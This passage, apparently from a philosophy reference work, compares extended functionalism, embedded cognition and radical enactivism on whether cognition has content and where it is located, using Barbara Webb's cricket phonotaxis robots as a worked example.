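Extended functionalists can also reply that an AI system could be part of a mind without being a mind itself. Thompson allows a manufactured limb to become part of a living person. If Mara's assistant had a similar place in her life, it might belong to the system that makes sense of her world, even if it couldn't make sense of anything without her. Enactivists couldn't exclude it just because it isn't alive, though they would still ask whether she regulates the assistant or it regulates her, and whether she thinks *through* it or merely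 reads what it writes.

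## The objection that basic cognition has no content

Autopoietic enactivists say that a bacterium swimming towards sugar makes sense of its surroundings. Radical enactivists also start from what organisms do, but they deny that the most basic kinds of cognition have any content. A state with content represents the world as being a certain way, and it is incorrect if the world isn't that way. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue for this view in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). On their account, basic cognition comes first in evolution and in a child's development, but it also includes the skilled handiwork of adults.

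Hutto and Myin argue that basic cognition has no content mainly because of what they call the hard problem of content. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, but the rings are neither true nor false. Hutto and Myin think nobody has explained, in terms natural science could accept, how such a regular connection could become a representation that is true or false. According to Piekarski's summary of their view in *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game* (2017), content comes only with language and culture. Wheeler replies that an unsolved problem may just be an interesting one to work on, and that scientists should replace an established framework only when a rival explains more.

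Hutto and Myin describe basic minds as "extensive", meaning that they involve the world from the start. They think extended functionalists treat the mind as normally in the head and extending beyond it only in special cases, as when Otto uses his notebook. In *Extensive enactivism*, Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin (2014) contrast their view with distributed cognition, an approach associated with the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins. Hutchins lets researchers draw the boundary wherever it suits the phenomenon they are studying, which is sometimes at the skin. Extensive enactivists reject the skin as a boundary for basic minds.

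### From representation to the brain

Wheeler finds in these writings an argument that extended functionalists can't establish their own conclusion:

1. To say what belongs to a mind, functionalists need a way to tell cognitive processes from others.
2. The only workable way is to appeal to representational content.
3. The content that makes something cognitive is underived, and only states of the brain have it.
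4. So functionalists should conclude that cognition takes place in the brain.

Radical enactivists avoid the conclusion by denying that basic cognition has content. This argument is partly Wheeler's reconstruction, since Hutto and Myin sometimes say instead that the two sides are in a stalemate because both assume content.

Hutto and colleagues argue at length for step 2. Suppose a functionalist describes the mind as a computer without saying what its states are about. The same string of 0s and 1s can stand for a word, a number or a shape, and the philosopher John Searle pointed out that one could assign 0s and 1s to any object. Gualtiero Piccinini's theory of computation avoids this problem without relying on meaning. But a pocket calculator also computes, so a functionalist would still have to say which computations are cognitive.

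They also don't think Rupert's integrated mechanisms solve the problem. A car contains integrated mechanisms, and tampering with the engine changes how the car moves. But changing the condition of the road affects the driving too, and driving doesn't happen inside the car.

Hutto and colleagues also reject Clark's appeal to common sense. David Lewis told common-sense functionalists to collect only platitudes about the mind, meaning claims that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. People disagree about whether Otto believes what is in his notebook, so the claim that he does can't be a platitude. Chalmers concedes that common sense might favour the critics and recommends "a little revisionism". Hutto and colleagues answer that a theory justified by common sense loses that justification when it corrects common sense.

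That is a good objection to Clark, but it doesn't affect Wheeler, who wants a scientific mark of the cognitive. Step 2 also claims more than Hutto and colleagues show, because they criticize several ways of doing without content but don't prove that every way must fail.

Wheeler answers step 3 with Clark's Martian, whose memory includes parts with only derived content. If radical enactivists accept such mixtures, a written page might be part of a mind, and step 4 doesn't follow. They could instead insist that every part must have underived content, but Wheeler sees no reason for this except to keep representation tied to the brain.

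### Whether minds without content reach into the world

Hutto and colleagues think that if cognition has no content, there is "no clear scientific rationale" for taking it to be anything smaller than an organism's whole interaction with its surroundings. They compare the debate over extended minds to a dispute between political parties over tax laws, which would end if the country abolished taxation. Similarly, if basic minds have no content, nobody needs to ask where the vehicles of that content are. Wheeler replies that a process without content still has physical parts that carry it out, and we can ask where those are.

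Some of Hutto and colleagues' evidence concerns affordances, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer a particular creature. A chair affords sitting to a person but not to a blue whale. Chemero surveyed 116 papers on how animals explore objects and found that most didn't describe the objects well enough for anyone to repeat the work. Whether an animal can climb on the object, for instance, makes a difference. Because Hutto and colleagues have ruled out the view that the animal represents such properties internally, they conclude that the explanation must include the objects themselves.

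An embedded theorist can agree, because an explanation may mention an object only as something the animal responds to. As Wheeler points out, the mechanisms that make an animal sensitive to affordances could all be inside it, and they need not represent anything. Wheeler's example is how a female cricket finds a singing male, which Hutto and Myin themselves use to illustrate cognition without content.

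### A cricket's ears and four simulated neurons

Female crickets can find a male in complete darkness by walking or flying towards his song. In the species that the roboticist Barbara Webb and her colleagues studied most, the song is a tone of about 4.7 kilohertz in short bursts, or syllables. Webb used robots to test whether a female could find the male by a simpler process than first recognizing the song and then working out where it is coming from.

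A cricket's ears are on its front legs, only a centimetre or two apart, making it hard to tell which side a sound is coming from. But a tube connects them, so each eardrum receives sound from outside and, slightly later, from the other ear. Webb and Reeve describe an electronic version in *Robot Models of Cricket Auditory Behaviour*. It has two microphones 18 millimetres apart, a quarter of the song's wavelength. The circuit delays each microphone's signal by 53 microseconds, a quarter of a cycle, and subtracts it from the other's signal.

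Suppose the song comes directly from the left. It reaches the right microphone a quarter of a cycle late, and the circuit delays it by another quarter. It is now exactly out of step with the sound at the left microphone, so subtracting it doubles the left signal. On the right, the direct and delayed sounds are both a quarter of a cycle late, so they cancel. For a song coming from an angle θ to the left of straight ahead, an idealized circuit gives

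> left signal = 2 sin(45° + 45° × sin θ)
>
> right signal = 2 sin(45° − 45° × sin θ),

where 1 is the strength of the sound at a single microphone. Both signals are 1.41 when the song is straight ahead. At 30 degrees to the left they are 1.85 and 0.77, and at 90 degrees they are 2 and 0.

If a tone of twice the frequency came directly from the left, it would give no signal on either side, because each quarter-cycle delay would become half a cycle. The arrangement that lets the robot locate the song therefore also helps it distinguish the song from sounds of other pitches. When the researchers played two songs of different pitch together, the robot was more likely to approach the one at 4.7 kilohertz, although it had no separate filter for pitch.

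Webb and Harrison's *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots* describes a robot that used these ears and four simulated neurons. On each side, an auditory neuron excited a motor neuron, which turned the robot to that side. The auditory neuron with the stronger signal fired earlier and weakened the connection on the other side, so the robot usually turned toward the stronger signal.

The connections also weakened quickly with use and needed a pause to recover, so they passed on mainly the start of each syllable. One start wasn't usually enough to make the robot turn. Suppose, for illustration, that each start adds 1 unit of activity to the motor neuron, which fires at 1.7, and that half the activity remains when the next syllable starts. The activity rises to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and the robot turns. In a slower song, only a fifth might remain each time, so the activity would rise to 1, 1.2 and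 1.24, and never exceed 1.25. In a very fast song, the connections would have no time to recover. The robot therefore turned only towards songs with roughly the right rhythm, though no part of it first identified the song.

The researchers tested the robot much as biologists had tested crickets:

| What the robot heard | What it did |
|---|---|
| songs with syllables every 18 to 82 milliseconds | tracked only those with intervals from 26 to 58 milliseconds |
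| a song from directly above | turned as if tracking it, but in no consistent direction |
| the same song, with a continuous sound added from one side | headed away from the continuous sound |
| the same song from two loudspeakers | tracked one of them, preferring the louder |
| one song with syllables every 40 milliseconds and another with syllables every 60 | tracked the faster song |

Crickets behave very similarly. Biologists had taken some of these results as evidence that crickets have one mechanism for recognizing a song and another for choosing between songs, but the robot had neither.

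A larger robot reached the loudspeaker in 20 of 22 indoor trials. When the researchers made its left motor run 20% faster than the right, it succeeded in only five of ten. They then added a visual reflex that corrected unintended turns, and the robot went directly to the loudspeaker in all but one trial (Webb, 2001, *View From the Boundary*). In a later outdoor test, a robot with six spoked wheels and a more elaborate neural circuit found a loudspeaker on uneven grass in 29 of 30 trials, from as far as 7 metres away (Reeve, Webb and colleagues, 2005, *New technologies for testing a model of cricket phonotaxis*).

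### A prediction that failed

The four-neuron circuit predicts that a cricket hearing sound from both sides will turn towards the side where the sound starts slightly earlier. Webb and Reeve report that real crickets didn't do this. In another test, called split song, researchers play alternate syllables from opposite sides. Webb and Scutt (2000), in *A simple latency-dependent spiking-neuron model of cricket phonotaxis*, had already noted that the robot failed to match crickets in this test. Crickets steer towards each syllable within about 50 milliseconds, before they could have detected the rhythm. They even turn towards a chirp with the wrong rhythm in the middle of a normal song.

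Crickets therefore seem to have a fast steering reflex and a slower process that recognizes the song and strengthens the reflex for a few seconds. Webb and Reeve gave a later robot a circuit of this kind. The robot reproduced most of these observations, although its path across open ground was smoother than a cricket's. Neuroscience News' *Neural Circuit in the Cricket Brain Detects the Rhythm* reports that Cambridge zoologists have since found a recognition circuit in the cricket's brain. The circuit delays each pulse by the normal gap between pulses, so the delayed pulse coincides with the next one only if the rhythm is right.

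De Wit argues that nothing in the robot's neural network identifies the song, so finding a mate is not a process confined to the brain. The argument fits the four-neuron robot, but in real crickets a neural circuit seems to identify the rhythm. This finding is compatible with Hutto and Myin's view, because they deny that basic minds have content but don't deny that brains have specialized circuits.

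Webb also warns against assuming that a neuron represents a song because it fires in response to it. In the four-neuron robot, the firing rate of some neurons matched the robot's preferences among songs, as the firing rate of supposed "recognition neurons" does in crickets, but it had no effect on the steering. The firing represented the song only in the sense that the current in a wire represents the position of a switch. Webb contrasts this with an ant that uses landmarks to stand for its nest, because the ant can perceive both.

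### Three descriptions of the same robot

An embedded theorist would say that any cognitive work in the four-neuron robot happens in its neurons. On this view, the ears give the neurons a convenient signal, and the song is an outside cue that the robot depends on. Wheeler uses the case to show that this account does not require attributing representations to the robot.

An extended functionalist would look at the role being filled, which is to turn a tiny difference in arrival time into a difference in strength. A tube helps to fill this role in the cricket, and an electronic circuit fills it in the robot. If the role is part of a cognitive process, the tube is one of its realizers, although it isn't neural. The song is harder to include, because the female's approach changes how loud it is at her ears but need not change how the male sings. The singing may therefore fail half of Craver's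 test for components, as gravity did. An extended functionalist also needs a reason to call the process cognitive. Wheeler's own mark of the cognitive, based on symbol systems, doesn't provide one, because the robot doesn't combine or rearrange symbols.

A radical enactivist would say that the cognition is the tracking itself, which involves the robot's ears, neurons and movements as well as the song. On this view, no part of the process represents where the loudspeaker is, and the cognition is not confined to any smaller part of it.

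On all three descriptions, changing the distance between the microphones or cutting a connection between neurons would make tracking worse. Experiments with split song refuted a hypothesis about the circuit, but each side can redescribe the new circuit in its own terms. Hutto and colleagues say that experiments can reveal the limits of cognition, and cite researchers who fitted dogs with eye-trackers to find out which human gestures the dogs follow. That experiment shows what dogs are sensitive to, but not whether a pointing hand is part of a dog's mind.

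Experiments might tell us more about content. If the male stopped singing, and the female walked round a wall and then headed for where he had been, she would seem to have kept some record of his position. That would be harder to explain without representation. But the record could be in her brain or, as with the ball-catching agents, in a trail on the ground, so settling whether she represented his position wouldn't tell us where the representation was. *From Notebooks to Institutions* likewise argues that what it means for cognition to extend depends on what one thinks cognition consists of, and the three sides disagree about that before they measure anything.

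### Later replies and the return of content

In 2014, Hutto and colleagues responded to an earlier version of Wheeler's criticism. One could defend them by saying that giving up content only removes an obstacle to placing minds in the world. Wheeler objects that they claim more, because they say that giving up content "aligns perfectly" with treating cognition as extensive. He also argues that content doesn't favour the brain, in which case it was never an obstacle. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't rule out the embedded description of the cricket.

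Villalobos and Silverman, in *Extended functionalism, radical enactivism, and the autopoietic theory of cognition*, agree with Wheeler that radical enactivists haven't shown that minds extend into the world. They blame the unequal roles that radical enactivists still give to the cognitive system and its environment. The cricket example illustrates this inequality, with the female as the tracker and the song as the thing tracked. They think the original theory of autopoiesis avoids this problem.

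Radical enactivists have also tried to explain what content-free minds can do. *A New, Better BET*, a defence of a radical enactivist account of basic emotions, repeats the complaint that functionalism provides only outlines for hypotheses. It also rejects the objection that emotions without content couldn't be subject to any standards. In *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), Hutto and Myin set out to explain how thought with content arises naturally, while maintaining that minds capable of it differ in kind from basic ones. *From Deed to Word* objects that practices involving content are just an extension of action, so there is no need to posit a difference in kind.

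Otto's note and the written 2,082 both belong to practices of language and arithmetic, so radical enactivists can agree that using them involves content. If content were always a reason to locate thinking in the brain, they would have to place long multiplication there too. They could answer that the figures get their content from public practices, so their content is no reason to locate the thinking in the brain. But an extended functionalist can give the same answer, and can then reject step 3 without appealing to the Martian.
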